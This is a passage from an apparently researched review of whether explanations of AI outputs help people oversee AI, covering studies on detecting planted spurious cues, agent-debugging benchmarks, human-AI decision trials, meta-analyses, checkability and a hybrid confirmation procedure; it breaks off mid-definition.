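The researchers also ran a study in which people failed to identify defective models from the highlighted images. The participants relied mainly on whether the models' predictions looked right, which they could have judged without any explanation. That is a sensible way to detect a model that makes obvious mistakes, but it doesn't work for a model that gives right answers for a bad reason. For example, it would miss the wolf detector that responded to snow, as long as every wolf in the test pictures was standing in snow.

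*Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examined what happens when the user doesn't know which false cue to look for. The researchers planted cues in the training data and confirmed that the resulting models relied on them. They tested three kinds of explanation: highlighted inputs, scores for how much the model used a given concept, and lists of the training examples that had influenced it most.

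None of the three was effective when the cue was unknown, and they did especially badly with cues that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. A saliency map can highlight the background, but it can't show that the model is using the blur rather than the grass. A concept score has a more basic limitation, because somebody has to think of the concept before the software can score it.

The highlighting methods also sometimes suggested that a model relied on a false cue when it did not. A developer who believed them would spend days trying to fix a fault that didn't exist. She might also stop trusting the tool and ignore it when it was right.

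This is the strongest evidence against generalising from the Space Invaders study, where participants had a list of four possible blind spots that included the right one. Drawing up such a list is much of the work of finding a fault, and a tester without one may see the evidence without knowing which fault it points to.

### Letting people choose what to see

One response is to let users investigate their own suspicions instead of showing them a fixed set of explanations. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2024) retrieves video clips of an agent that match a user's description. With a simulated car on a highway, for example, a user can ask for clips in which the car starts in lane 1 and ends in lane 4. If something looks odd, she can narrow the request to clips in which the car stays behind another vehicle. She enters each request in a form. The software translates it into temporal logic, a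 formal language for statements about the order of events, and searches a library of recorded clips. The highway form allows 30,000 different requests.

The system lets a user test a hypothesis about the agent, though it doesn't explain anything in the usual sense, since the clips are just recordings of what the agent did. The researchers noticed that an agent playing Frogger, in which a frog has to cross a busy road, sometimes hopped backwards for no apparent reason. A user who suspects that it is dodging cars can ask for clips in which it hops backwards even though the road ahead is clear. If there are plenty of them, her hypothesis is wrong.

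Amitai and colleagues tested the system on a debugging task with people who knew some AI. They report that its users performed better than people given a fixed summary of the agent's important moments, and that its users formed their own hypotheses and confirmed or refuted them. The study had only 13 participants, all students, in groups of eight and five. With groups this small, even a result of seven successes out of eight against one out of five would be only just statistically significant.

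The benefit also took time to appear. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, acknowledge that people with the fixed summary had more correct hypotheses at first, and that ASQ-IT users pulled ahead only after repeated checking. This makes sense, because a form that allows 30,000 requests gives no guidance on which to make, while a good summary can suggest where to start. The freedom to ask questions may help little with a fault that nobody suspects until something else has raised the suspicion.

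### Judging an explanation by the repair

Experiments like these are slow and expensive, and each one uses its own faults, so nobody can say which explanation method is best at revealing faults. Rachum and colleagues propose a common test, EvalXRL, which measures an explanation by how well somebody can use it to fix a broken agent. They published the design in August 2026, before they had any results.

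The somebody is an AI coding agent, which costs far less than human participants. It receives a deliberately broken agent, the agent's code and one explanation method, which it can use repeatedly as it tests its ideas. It then submits a repair. The score is

(*P*_repaired − *P*_broken) / (*P*_clean − *P*_broken)

where *P* is the agent's performance at its task and "clean" refers to a version without the fault. A score of 0 means that the repair achieved nothing, and 1 means that it restored full performance.

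The planned faults are more realistic than a rule about odd numbers of marines. One agent, which controls the cooling in a data centre, has a sensor that reads 5°C too high. Another collects treasure on a small grid and gives too little weight to future rewards, because each further step multiplies a reward's value by 0.3 instead of 0.99. A large treasure worth 10 points that is five steps away then counts for only 0.02, while a small one worth 1 point next to the agent counts for 0.3, so the agent chooses small treasures. Someone watching the agent would easily notice this behaviour. Finding the cause is harder, because an agent could behave the same way if the designers had set the reward for large treasures too low.

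The design includes two comparisons that many studies of explanations lack. In the first, the coding agent has no explanation method, only the code and its own experiments. In the second, it gets a plain description of the fault, which indicates roughly how much any explanation could help. Each method is judged only on what it adds to the first. Rachum and colleagues predict that at least one method will make repairs worse for at least one fault, by drawing attention to a real symptom that is not the cause.

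A good score would not show that the method helps people. Language models read structured text well, but many explanations are images made for people. Rachum and colleagues expect that a method that fails with a coding agent is unlikely to help a person, but they don't assume that a method that succeeds with an agent will. They suggest interviewing about a dozen human programmers to compare them with the agents. The test also suits developers better than the lay users DARPA had in mind. For example, a vehicle's operator may need to know that it fails in fog even if she can't retrain it.

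*ReplayRCA*, a benchmark from October 2026, applies a similar idea to AI agents that use software tools to carry out tasks. A language model reads the transcript of a failed run, names the one step at which a different action would have saved it, and supplies that action. The software resets the environment to just before that step, substitutes the new action and lets the agent continue alone. It does this several times, and the score is the share of replays in which the agent completes the task. This is a strict test of a diagnosis, because a plausible explanation scores nothing unless the fix works. But each score concerns a single run, so a reviewer could fix a hundred runs without noticing that they had all failed for the same reason.

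## The effect of explanations on decisions made with AI advice

If explanations help people oversee AI, they should lead people to reject wrong answers they would otherwise have accepted. To test this, an experimenter has to let people follow or overrule an AI's advice, with and without explanations. Such a trial tests the whole argument for explanations as oversight at once, so a failure doesn't show which premise is false, but a success is stronger evidence than any test of understanding. Much of the best evidence of this kind comes from researchers outside DARPA's program.

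### People and AI of equal skill

By 2020, several studies had reported that people decide better when an AI explains its recommendations. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu et al., 2020) pointed out that the AI in these studies was usually much better at the task than the people were. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% of the time with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. When the gap is that wide, anything that makes people follow the AI's advice more often will raise their scores. The hotel review study therefore can't show whether the explanations improved people's judgment or only persuaded them.

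Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Some people judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive or negative, and others answered 20 questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the law questions. The researchers recruited 1,626 people on Mechanical Turk and ended up with about 100 per condition. They told everyone the correct answer after each decision. For the reviews, they paid a bonus for accuracy above 90%, which nobody could earn by copying the AI.

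The comparison group saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence score. Other groups also saw explanations. For reviews, the explanations highlighted words chosen by LIME or passages chosen by one of the researchers. For law questions, a researcher wrote a short argument for each possible answer. Even a wrong recommendation therefore came with an argument supporting it, as often happens when a language model writes its own rationale.

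With beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence were right 89% of the time, more often than either people or the AI alone. When LIME's highlights were added, accuracy was 88%. No kind of explanation significantly improved on the confidence score in any of the three tasks. Passages chosen by a person did no better than LIME's, so poor explanation software can't be the whole reason for the lack of improvement.

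These averages combine two opposite effects. When the AI was right, people who saw an explanation of its answer did better than people who saw only its confidence. When it was wrong, they did worse on beer reviews and law questions but about 5% better on book reviews, perhaps because most people could see those mistakes for themselves and learned to rely on the AI less. Bansal and colleagues conclude that explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was right. The evidence for this is somewhat weaker than the size of the study suggests. The paper gives significance tests for overall accuracy but not separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong. Each set of reviews also contained only eight of the AI's mistakes, so a different eight might have given a different result, as happened with the book reviews.

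The confidence score was also hard to improve on. In each set of reviews, seven of the AI's eight mistakes were among the 25 answers it was least confident about. Someone who judged those 25 herself and accepted the other 25 unread would have left only one mistake unchecked. To be useful, an explanation has to improve on decisions made with the confidence score alone, and many studies didn't test this because they showed no one a confidence score.

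The researchers also tried an "adaptive" explanation, which highlighted evidence for the opposite answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed less with the AI's unsure recommendations, but their accuracy didn't significantly improve. Of those 25 recommendations, 18 were right, so to improve their accuracy people had to identify the seven that were wrong.

Few people seem to have used the explanations for oversight. In a sample of 409 written answers about how they had used the AI, 138 people mentioned using the explanations. Of these, 29 had used them to get through the text faster and only 17 to check the AI's reasoning.

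### A model that hides nothing

A highlight from LIME may misrepresent the model. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) avoided this problem by showing people the model itself, a linear regression that predicted apartment prices on New York's Upper West Side. The model multiplied each feature, such as floor area, by a fixed weight and added up the results, so seeing the weights gave people a perfectly faithful explanation.

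In the first experiment, 1,250 people on Mechanical Turk estimated apartment prices. One group had no model. The others saw predictions from a model that used either two or eight features, and some of them also saw its weights. The researchers matched the two versions of the model so closely that their rounded predictions differed for only one of the test apartments. Everyone practiced on ten apartments, seeing the real price each time, and then estimated the prices of twelve more.

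The last two apartments were unusual. One, invented by the researchers, had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so the bathrooms alone contributed more than $1 million, and the prediction was almost certainly far too high. People who could see the model's weights had the cause of the mistake on their screens.

They still corrected it less than people who saw only the prediction. Failure to understand the model doesn't explain this, because the people who saw the weights of the two-feature version predicted its output better than everyone else. A second experiment, with 750 new people and prices closer to the American median, gave the same result. So the first two premises of the argument held here, since the explanation was faithful by design and the measurements showed that people understood the model, but people still became worse at dealing with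 a large mistake.

Two further experiments suggest why. In the third, people estimated every price before they saw the model. Those who then saw its weights corrected its mistakes better than people shown the weights in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some people saw a note pointing out that an apartment had an unusual layout, and for them the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the weights had overloaded people with information, so they overlooked the strange number of bathrooms. If so, a one-line warning about the apartment helped people oversee the model more than seeing all of its weights did.

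The finding rests mainly on a single invented apartment, though thousands of people saw it. On the ordinary apartments, people did better with the model than without it, and would have done even better by copying its estimates, so the finding doesn't mean they should have trusted the model less in general. But on the other unusual apartment, a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people without a model came closer to the actual price than people with one.

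### Clinicians and a biased model

People on Mechanical Turk might miss things that a professional would notice, so Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in a trial published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023. According to the university's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the clinicians read real cases of patients with respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Each clinician saw nine cases. An AI model rated how likely each disease was. The Hospitalist reports that 226 clinicians, chosen at random, also got explanations and the other 231 did not.

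The explanations were heat maps laid over the chest X-ray. For some cases, the ratings came from a model trained to be reasonably accurate, and for others, from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older, and its heat map highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs.

Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were correct about 73% of the time. The table shows changes from that baseline in percentage points. The last figure combines the loss with the 2.3-point improvement that Healthcare Dive reports for the explanations.

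| | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | about −9.0 |

The heat maps recovered about a fifth of the accuracy lost to the biased model, and that improvement was not statistically significant. Unlike in the beer reviews, they didn't appear to make people follow bad advice more. They added 2.3 points with the biased model and 1.5 with the standard one, which resembles Turek's lesson that explanations help more when the AI is wrong. But clinicians with the biased model and its heat maps were still much less accurate than clinicians with no AI.

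This result is disappointing because the conditions were favourable. The clinicians were professionals, the fault affected a whole class of patients, and the heat map revealed it by highlighting an area that has little to do with pneumonia. In one example, the patient didn't have pneumonia and the map plainly highlighted areas outside the lungs, yet some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia. However, the participants in the Space Invaders study, who did find a hidden fault, knew there was one to look for. The clinicians saw only a few cases from a model that the researchers had presented as a predictor of pneumonia, and their job was to diagnose the patient, not to test the software.

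The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers of medical AI to make their models' logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. The trial suggests that clinicians will still miss much of the harm a biased model does, at least when they see only a heat map and have not been trained to recognize a biased model.

When an AI's advice is good, explanations can improve decisions less. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a literature review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% when a saliency map was added. The last increase was not significant, and practice could account for some of it, since the surgeons went through the three conditions in that order.

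### The pooled evidence

A single trial can give a misleading result, especially when the effect is small. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 27 articles on classification tasks, in which people choose between fixed answers. Because the studies scored performance differently, Haag used a standardized effect size, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary.

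People given AI advice with explanations did 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no support, but only 0.09 standard deviations better than people given the advice alone. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the advice.

The estimate has changed little as the evidence has grown. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) found 0.07 in a much smaller set of studies. *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2024), an earlier version of the 2026 analysis, found 0.09. The table gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

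| | Schemmer and colleagues, 2022 | Haag, 2024 | Haag, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | 9 | 14 | 27 |
| Explanations and AI, compared with no support | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) | 0.48 (0.21 to 0.75) | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) |
| Explanations and AI, compared with AI-only support | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) | 0.09 (−0.01 to 0.18) | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |

Only the 2026 estimate for explanations is statistically significant, mainly because the larger sample narrowed the interval. An effect of 0.09 is tiny. A randomly chosen person from the group with explanations would score higher than one from the group without about 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. In the beer-review task, individual scores had a standard deviation of 5 or 6 percentage points, so 0.09 would be about half a point, or one more correct decision in every 200.

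The small size of this effect also explains why results differ between studies. An experiment would need about 1,900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With 100 people per group, an experiment has that chance only if the effect is at least about 0.4, so most trials of that size will find no significant effect, and the few that find one will tend to overestimate it.

Even 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, meaning the chance that flaws in its design or reporting distorted the result. Common problems were poorly described randomisation and participants excluded after the experiment had begun. The effect of explanations was 0.05 and not significant in low-risk studies, 0.11 in studies with some concerns, and 0.28 in high-risk studies. Only four studies were high-risk, but without them the overall effect falls to 0.07 and is no longer significant.

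The kind of explanation made no significant difference. Feature weights and highlights had an effect of 0.11, similar examples 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02. Individual explanations can still be better or worse, because two highlights can differ a great deal in how easily a reader can use them to check the answer.

An average near zero could also result from large effects in opposite directions. Schemmer and colleagues calculated a prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new study would probably lie, of −0.59 to 0.74, which is wide enough to include serious harm and substantial benefit. Haag's larger set was more consistent, and most of the remaining variation came from five unusual results. Removing them left the average at 0.10.

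The two analyses also differ in what they count as an explanation. Schemmer and colleagues included confidence scores, which left them with no AI-only group from Bansal's trial because even its comparison group saw those scores. Haag classified confidence scores as AI-only support. That seems the better choice for oversight, because a confidence score gives a warning about an answer but no reason for it. But it also means that Haag's 0.09 combines comparisons against a bare recommendation with comparisons against a recommendation plus a confidence score, which is harder to improve on.

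### What an average accuracy can hide

Haag and Schemmer pooled accuracy, not the catch rate. A search for a pooled estimate of overreliance turned up none.

Even an accuracy gain as small as Haag's could come with a much lower catch rate. Suppose an AI is right on 840 of 1,000 cases, the same rate as in Bansal's reviews, and explanations raise people's accuracy by half a point, or five more correct decisions. People could achieve that gain by catching five more of the 160 wrong answers, which would raise the catch rate by 3 points. They could also achieve it by accepting 17 more of the right answers and catching 12 fewer of the wrong ones, which would lower the catch rate by more than 7 points. A meta-analysis of accuracy would record the same half-point gain in both cases.

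Some study designs make the problem worse. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports the benefit stated in its title, but the study used only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. Participants in such a study can get a perfect score by accepting all the advice, so an explanation that made them completely credulous would look ideal. The researchers acknowledge that incorrect advice could impair people's performance.

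The trials that report results separately for correct and wrong advice don't agree well enough to establish how explanations affect people's ability to catch errors. Explanations seem to have lowered the share of wrong advice that people caught with beer reviews and law questions, and raised it with book reviews. Seeing the model's weights made people correct a large error in apartment pricing less, but Haag's analysis excludes those experiments because it covers only classification. Heat maps may have helped clinicians slightly when the advice was biased. It is reasonable to conclude that explanations often make people more willing to accept advice, but not that they always do. The size of the effect on acceptance of wrong advice is unknown. Researchers could probably estimate it from existing data if more of them published every participant's decisions.

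### Whether people had a chance to learn

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) was more pessimistic. It compared people working with AI to whichever of the two did better alone, a higher standard than people working alone. On average, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse. Combinations tended to do better than the human alone when the human was the better of the two, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), in which AI agents carry out the review and update it as new studies appear, puts the deficit at 0.35.

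This is compatible with Haag's finding that people do much better with AI than with no support, because a person can gain a lot from an AI's advice and still make it worse by interfering. When the task is to accept or reject an AI's answers, the person improves on the AI only if

(share of wrong answers × catch rate) > (share of right answers × false rejection rate)

To increase the number of correct decisions, an overseer's catch rate has to be more than 5.25 times her false rejection rate if the AI is right 84% of the time, and more than 19 times if it is right 95% of the time. An overseer who falls short of this will lower the number of correct decisions, but she may still be worth having if missed errors do much more harm than false alarms.

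Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy*, argue that the experiments were unfair to people. They reanalysed the 74 studies behind Vaccaro's result and found that the typical one lasted a single session, had no practice round and gave participants no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten gave such feedback in any condition. Without it, people have little chance to learn the AI's weaknesses or their own.

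The table gives their estimates of how the combination did compared with the better partner alone. Positive numbers mean the combination did better. The brackets contain 95% credible intervals, which probably contain the true values.

| | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| With explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |
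| Without explanations | −0.14 (−0.40 to 0.10) | −0.02 (−0.41 to 0.28) |

Feedback was associated with a large difference when people had explanations (0.60, interval 0 to 0.94) and little difference when they didn't. Berger and colleagues infer that explanations help only if people can use feedback to learn when to believe the AI. This is plausible, because someone who repeatedly sees LIME highlight a sarcastic "wonderful" as praise, and then learns that the review was negative, may start to distrust that kind of highlight. The cooking-video study, in which explanations clearly reduced errors, also gave people the correct answer after each question.

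The evidence for an effect of feedback is weaker than the size of the difference suggests. None of the 74 studies tested feedback by giving it to some participants and not others, so the comparison is between experiments with different tasks. Berger and colleagues found that other recorded differences between the studies didn't explain the pattern, but they couldn't check unrecorded ones. The estimate for explanations with feedback is based on 24 results, compared with 148 without feedback, and its interval includes zero. The only estimate in the table that is clearly different from zero is the negative one, for explanations without feedback.

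Bansal's trial shows how the positive estimate could mislead. Berger and colleagues list it among the five publications that provided both explanations and feedback, and its human-AI teams did better than either the person or the AI alone. But teams that got feedback and a confidence score with no explanation also did better than either alone, so a result can count in favour of explanations with feedback even when the explanations added nothing. Even with feedback after every decision, people accepted more of the AI's wrong answers when these came with explanations, at least with beer reviews and law questions.

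Berger and colleagues also looked at how people changed during an experiment, in three studies with the necessary data. With informative signals, people learned to agree with an AI that was better than they were. That raises accuracy, but it is a different skill from noticing the AI's mistakes.

An experiment that varied feedback and explanations separately, and counted decisions on right and wrong advice, could settle much of this. The result would still be hard to apply, because many overseers get feedback late or never. A bank that turns down an applicant doesn't find out whether she would have repaid the loan, and an intelligence analyst may never learn that a video clip she dismissed was important. An organisation could instead train its reviewers on old cases with known answers, including many that the AI got wrong. The choice of cases would matter. Poursabzi-Sangdeh's participants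 saw the real price after each of ten practice apartments, but the researchers had chosen these the same way as the ordinary apartments in the test, so the practice gave people little reason to expect a bad prediction for an apartment with three bathrooms and one bedroom.

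## Whether the reader can check the explanation

On average, explanations add almost nothing to AI advice, but a few experiments found a clear benefit. In the cooking-video study, for example, people could watch the moments the AI had marked and see the answer for themselves. Those explanations had high checkability, meaning that a reader could easily use them to verify that the answer itself was right.

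*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps someone decide whether to accept or reject a single piece of AI advice only to the extent that it lets her verify that advice. The paper does not make this claim about debugging a model, so the people who used altered pictures of Space Invaders to find a hidden fault are not a counterexample.

### A route through a maze

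The main example is a maze. The AI answers whether there is a way through and, if the answer is yes, draws the route. A person can then check the answer by following the line and looking for places where it crosses a wall, whereas without the drawing they would have to solve the maze themselves. They don't need to know how the AI found the route or how often it is right.

Fok and Weld compare this with a class of problems in computer science whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. One such problem is colouring a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match. For 30 countries, there are 3³⁰, or about 206 trillion, ways to colour them. But checking a finished colouring only requires comparing each pair of neighbours, and there are at most 84 pairs if every country is in one piece.

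Even in the maze, a valid route lets the reader confirm that "yes" is right, but a route through a wall doesn't show that "yes" is wrong, because there may still be another way out. A small change in the question can also remove the benefit. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, the reader can't tell from a route to one exit how far away the other two are. Fok and Weld expect that drawing the shortest route to each exit would help, although the reader would have to trust that each route was the shortest.

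Highlighted words in a review are much less useful. In one of their examples, a film review opens by praising the special effects, then complains about the characters and ends by calling the film terrible. The AI rates the review as positive and highlights the praise. The highlighted words are positive and may well have produced the rating, but they don't show what the rest of the review says. To check the rating, the reader has to read the whole review, which is the job the AI was supposed to help with.

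The same kind of highlighting can work well for another question. If an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the encyclopedia sentence that gives his birthplace, a reader who trusts the encyclopedia can check the answer by reading that sentence.

Whether an explanation can be checked also depends on the reader and the task. Fok and Weld borrow a list of conditions from psychologists who studied how one member of a group convinces the others of a correct answer. The group must share a language or a system of mathematics and have enough information to solve the problem. Members who can't solve it must know enough to recognise a correct solution, and the member who has solved it needs the ability, motivation and time to show them. Many uses of AI don't meet these conditions. For example, no explanation can let a judge verify that a defendant will be rearrested, because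 that depends partly on things that haven't happened yet.

To support their argument, Fok and Weld sorted 29 published results by whether the explanations let people verify the AI's answer. In all five cases where they did, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24. In those three, people who saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence also beat both, so the explanations may have added nothing.

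That is a very clean split, but Fok and Weld sorted the entries themselves, presumably knowing the results. Two of the entries involve multiple-choice questions on long texts, with written rationales as the explanations. Fok and Weld classed one as not checkable and the other, in which the rationales were interactive, as checkable. This may be right, since asking follow-up questions gives a reader more ways to test a rationale. But the sorting would be more convincing if independent judges had rated how checkable each explanation was before seeing how people performed.

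### True explanations of wrong answers

An explanation can be faithful to how a model works without helping the reader check its answers. The full list of weights in a large linear model describes exactly how the model reaches its answers, but nobody could use the list to verify one. An explanation can also let the reader check an answer while misrepresenting how the model reached it. Suppose an AI guesses from the general look of a maze that there is a way through, and a separate program then draws a route. The reader can trace the route to confirm that the answer is right, even though the AI didn't use a route to reach it.

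A reader who can verify a single decision can oversee it without a true account of the model or a correct mental model of it, though she still has to do the checking and act on what she finds. An operator deciding whether to send a vehicle on its next mission has no answer to check yet, so she still needs to know how the vehicle works.

An explanation that can't prove an answer right may still expose a bad reason for it, as with the snow behind the wolves. Fok and Weld give two reasons why this seldom helps with individual decisions. The AI may be wrong for a credible reason, as with the film review, so its explanation looks fine. It may also be right for a bad reason, in which case someone who rejects the answer because of the explanation will be making a mistake.

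They also show that a person can catch all of an AI's errors and still fail to correct many of them. In their hypothetical example, two people sort images into 1,000 categories with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Its explanations let both people always tell whether it is right. When it is wrong, they have to find the answer themselves, and one person succeeds 80% of the time and the other 50%. Both have a catch rate of 100% and a false rejection rate of zero, but the first gets 82% of the images right and the second only 55%.

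Fok and Weld criticise the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which depends on whether the AI turned out to be right. In their example, an AI gives the same advice on two identical loan applications, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. By the usual definition, following the advice was appropriate in only one case, although nobody could have told the two apart. They would instead call reliance appropriate when the person relied on whichever was more likely to be right, herself or the AI. Their objection is fair where outcomes depend on chance. It is weaker where a careful reviewer could have recognised that an answer was wrong, and those are the errors oversight is supposed to catch.

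### What a check costs

People will often skip a check that takes as much work as the task itself. If a share *q* of the AI's answers is wrong, accepting a wrong answer costs *L*, and a check that always exposes the error costs *c*, then checking is worthwhile only if

*c* < *qL*

If accepting a wrong answer leads to an hour of repair work and the AI is wrong 20% of the time, it makes sense to spend up to 12 minutes checking each answer. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, the limit is 36 seconds. So as AI becomes more accurate, explanations have to become quicker to check, or a sensible person will stop checking them.

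Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this idea in 2023 by having people solve mazes with an AI's help and varying how hard its advice was to check. *Don't be Fooled* reports that they showed explanations can reduce overreliance, and concluded that explanations do so only if they make the advice easier to verify. Fok and Weld list the study as one of five successes.

In *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, an article from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI, Vasconcelos gives a similar account of the disappointing result of an earlier experiment. People could check an AI's work on a reading task either by doing the reading themselves or by studying the AI's summary and explanation. The two were equally hard, so unsurprisingly people just accepted the AI's decision. The same reasoning may explain why written arguments didn't help people answer questions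 from the American law school admission test, since following such an argument can take as much thought as answering the question.

People prefer to avoid mental effort across a wide range of tasks, not only when they work with AI. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that Louise David and colleagues at Radboud University found this preference in an analysis of more than 100 studies.

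Some results fit the theory badly. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024) tested explanations on questions whose answers appear word for word in an accompanying text. These questions are much like the Einstein question, so highlights should have helped. The 136 participants worked with an AI that was right half the time. Depending on their group, they saw highlights from one of two automatic methods, highlights made by other people, a text explanation (in some cases from ChatGPT) or no explanation.

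The groups' scores did not differ significantly, but people in two groups without explanations scored higher on average than people who saw ChatGPT's explanations, the human highlights or the highlights from one of the automatic methods. People who saw the other automatic method's highlights scored best, although participants rated those highlights lowest for helpfulness, quality, satisfaction and trust. People who trusted the AI more and were more satisfied with its explanations tended to do worse.

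Pafla and colleagues see a dilemma, because a helpful explanation of a wrong answer makes people more likely to accept it. Their design exaggerates the problem somewhat. Their AI was wrong half the time, so people had good reason to distrust it. Those who read the text carefully would have scored well and lost trust in the AI whatever explanation they saw. The highlights may also have saved people little effort if the texts were quick to read.

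Logic puzzles are harder for the theory to explain, because people can in principle check every step of the reasoning. Yet *Don't be Fooled* describes an experiment by Cabitza and colleagues in which people were misled when the AI's advice and its explanation did not match. Evidently, people don't always check an explanation even when they can.

There is also some evidence that explanations can protect people from wrong recommendations without proving the recommendations wrong. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, by Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 200 people classified prices with an AI's help, and some of them saw which features had influenced its recommendation. The researchers measured how often people gave up a correct first judgment for a wrong recommendation. The explanations made the AI seem more transparent, which directly reduced these mistakes. But the perceived transparency also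 raised people's trust in the AI's competence and led them to assign more of the responsibility to it, and both changes were associated with more of these mistakes.

The direct benefit is hard to reconcile with Fok and Weld's argument, because a list of influential features doesn't let the reader verify a price. The account of why it happened is less well supported. Matschak and colleagues varied the explanations but measured trust and responsibility without varying them, so something else could explain the relation between those attitudes and the mistakes.

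### Making people judge for themselves

If people won't check voluntarily, a designer can make it harder for them to avoid thinking. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested several ways to do this, including making people decide before they see the AI's advice. Fok and Weld write that such designs can increase accuracy, but that people work more slowly, put in more effort or are less satisfied. The increase in accuracy is consistent with the apartment-price experiments, in which people corrected the model's large mistakes better if they had first made their own estimate.

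A less obvious problem is that people usually stick to their first answer. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets covering more than 41,000 decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. People disagreed with the AI in about a third of cases. In those cases, they usually kept their own answer, whether they or the AI was right.

Berger and colleagues propose that people shouldn't see the AI's advice at all. Their alternative, the hybrid confirmation tree, works as follows:

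1. A person judges the case without seeing the AI's answer.
2. The AI judges the same case.
3. If they agree, their answer stands.
4. If they disagree, a second person judges the case and breaks the tie.

No explanation is needed, because nobody has to decide whether to believe the AI. If people are right with probability *p* and the AI with probability *a*, and all of them err independently, the accuracy of the procedure is

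*pa* + *p*²(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*ap*

The terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the first person is right and the second person agrees with her, and where only the AI is right and the second person agrees with it. If people are right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, the combined accuracy is 82.6%, higher than either alone.

In all ten datasets, the procedure was more accurate than giving people AI advice, by 4.45 percentage points overall. Berger and colleagues also compared it with AI advice that came with explanations, under 16 sets of conditions. It was more accurate in 11, about the same in two and worse in three. All three worse results came from the study of fake hotel reviews, where people alone did little better than guessing and so, as tie-breakers, would reject many of the AI's right answers. The formula predicts about 70% accuracy for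 that task, 5 points less than people reached with the AI's advice.

These results come from a reanalysis in which Berger and colleagues paired decisions that people had made alone. Nobody worked as a tie-breaker, and a real one might behave differently if she knew that a colleague and the AI had disagreed.

The table shows what happened in the disputed cases.

| | Person who sees the AI's advice | Tie-breaker who does not |
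|---|---|---|
| Sides with the AI when it is right | 34% | 71% |
| Rejects the AI's answer when it is wrong | 80% | 47% |
| d′ | 0.43 | 0.48 |

Judging by d′, the tie-breakers were hardly better than people who saw the advice at telling right answers from wrong ones. They sided with the AI more often, which helped because the AI was right in most disputes. Out of every 100 cases, about 34 were disputed, and the AI was right in about 21 of those and wrong in about 13. On these averages, the tie-breakers would settle about 21 of the 34 disputes correctly, compared with about 18 for people who saw the advice. Siding with the AI in every dispute would also settle about 21 correctly.

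The procedure is therefore more accurate overall but worse at catching the AI's mistakes. Compared with people who saw the AI's advice, it was right 10.4 percentage points more often when the AI was right, but 11.9 points less often when the AI was wrong. The AI was right 77% of the time, so in 100 cases the procedure would reject about eight fewer right answers and accept about three more wrong ones. If accepting a wrong answer does more than about three times as much harm as rejecting a right one, showing people the AI's advice is safer. The procedure also needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task.

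Miller (2023) suggested another way to keep people thinking. The AI presents evidence for and against several options but doesn't recommend one. People then have no recommendation to accept blindly, but they have to read more and weigh the evidence themselves, so those who want to save time may well find this design the most annoying.

A related experiment suggests that hearing both sides helps even when the AI does give an answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people judged whether a language model's answers were right, and had an incentive to judge well. Some saw the model's reasoning trace, the text it writes while working towards an answer, and others saw explanations written afterwards. The researchers measured false trust, defined as

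(wrong answers judged right) / (all answers judged right)

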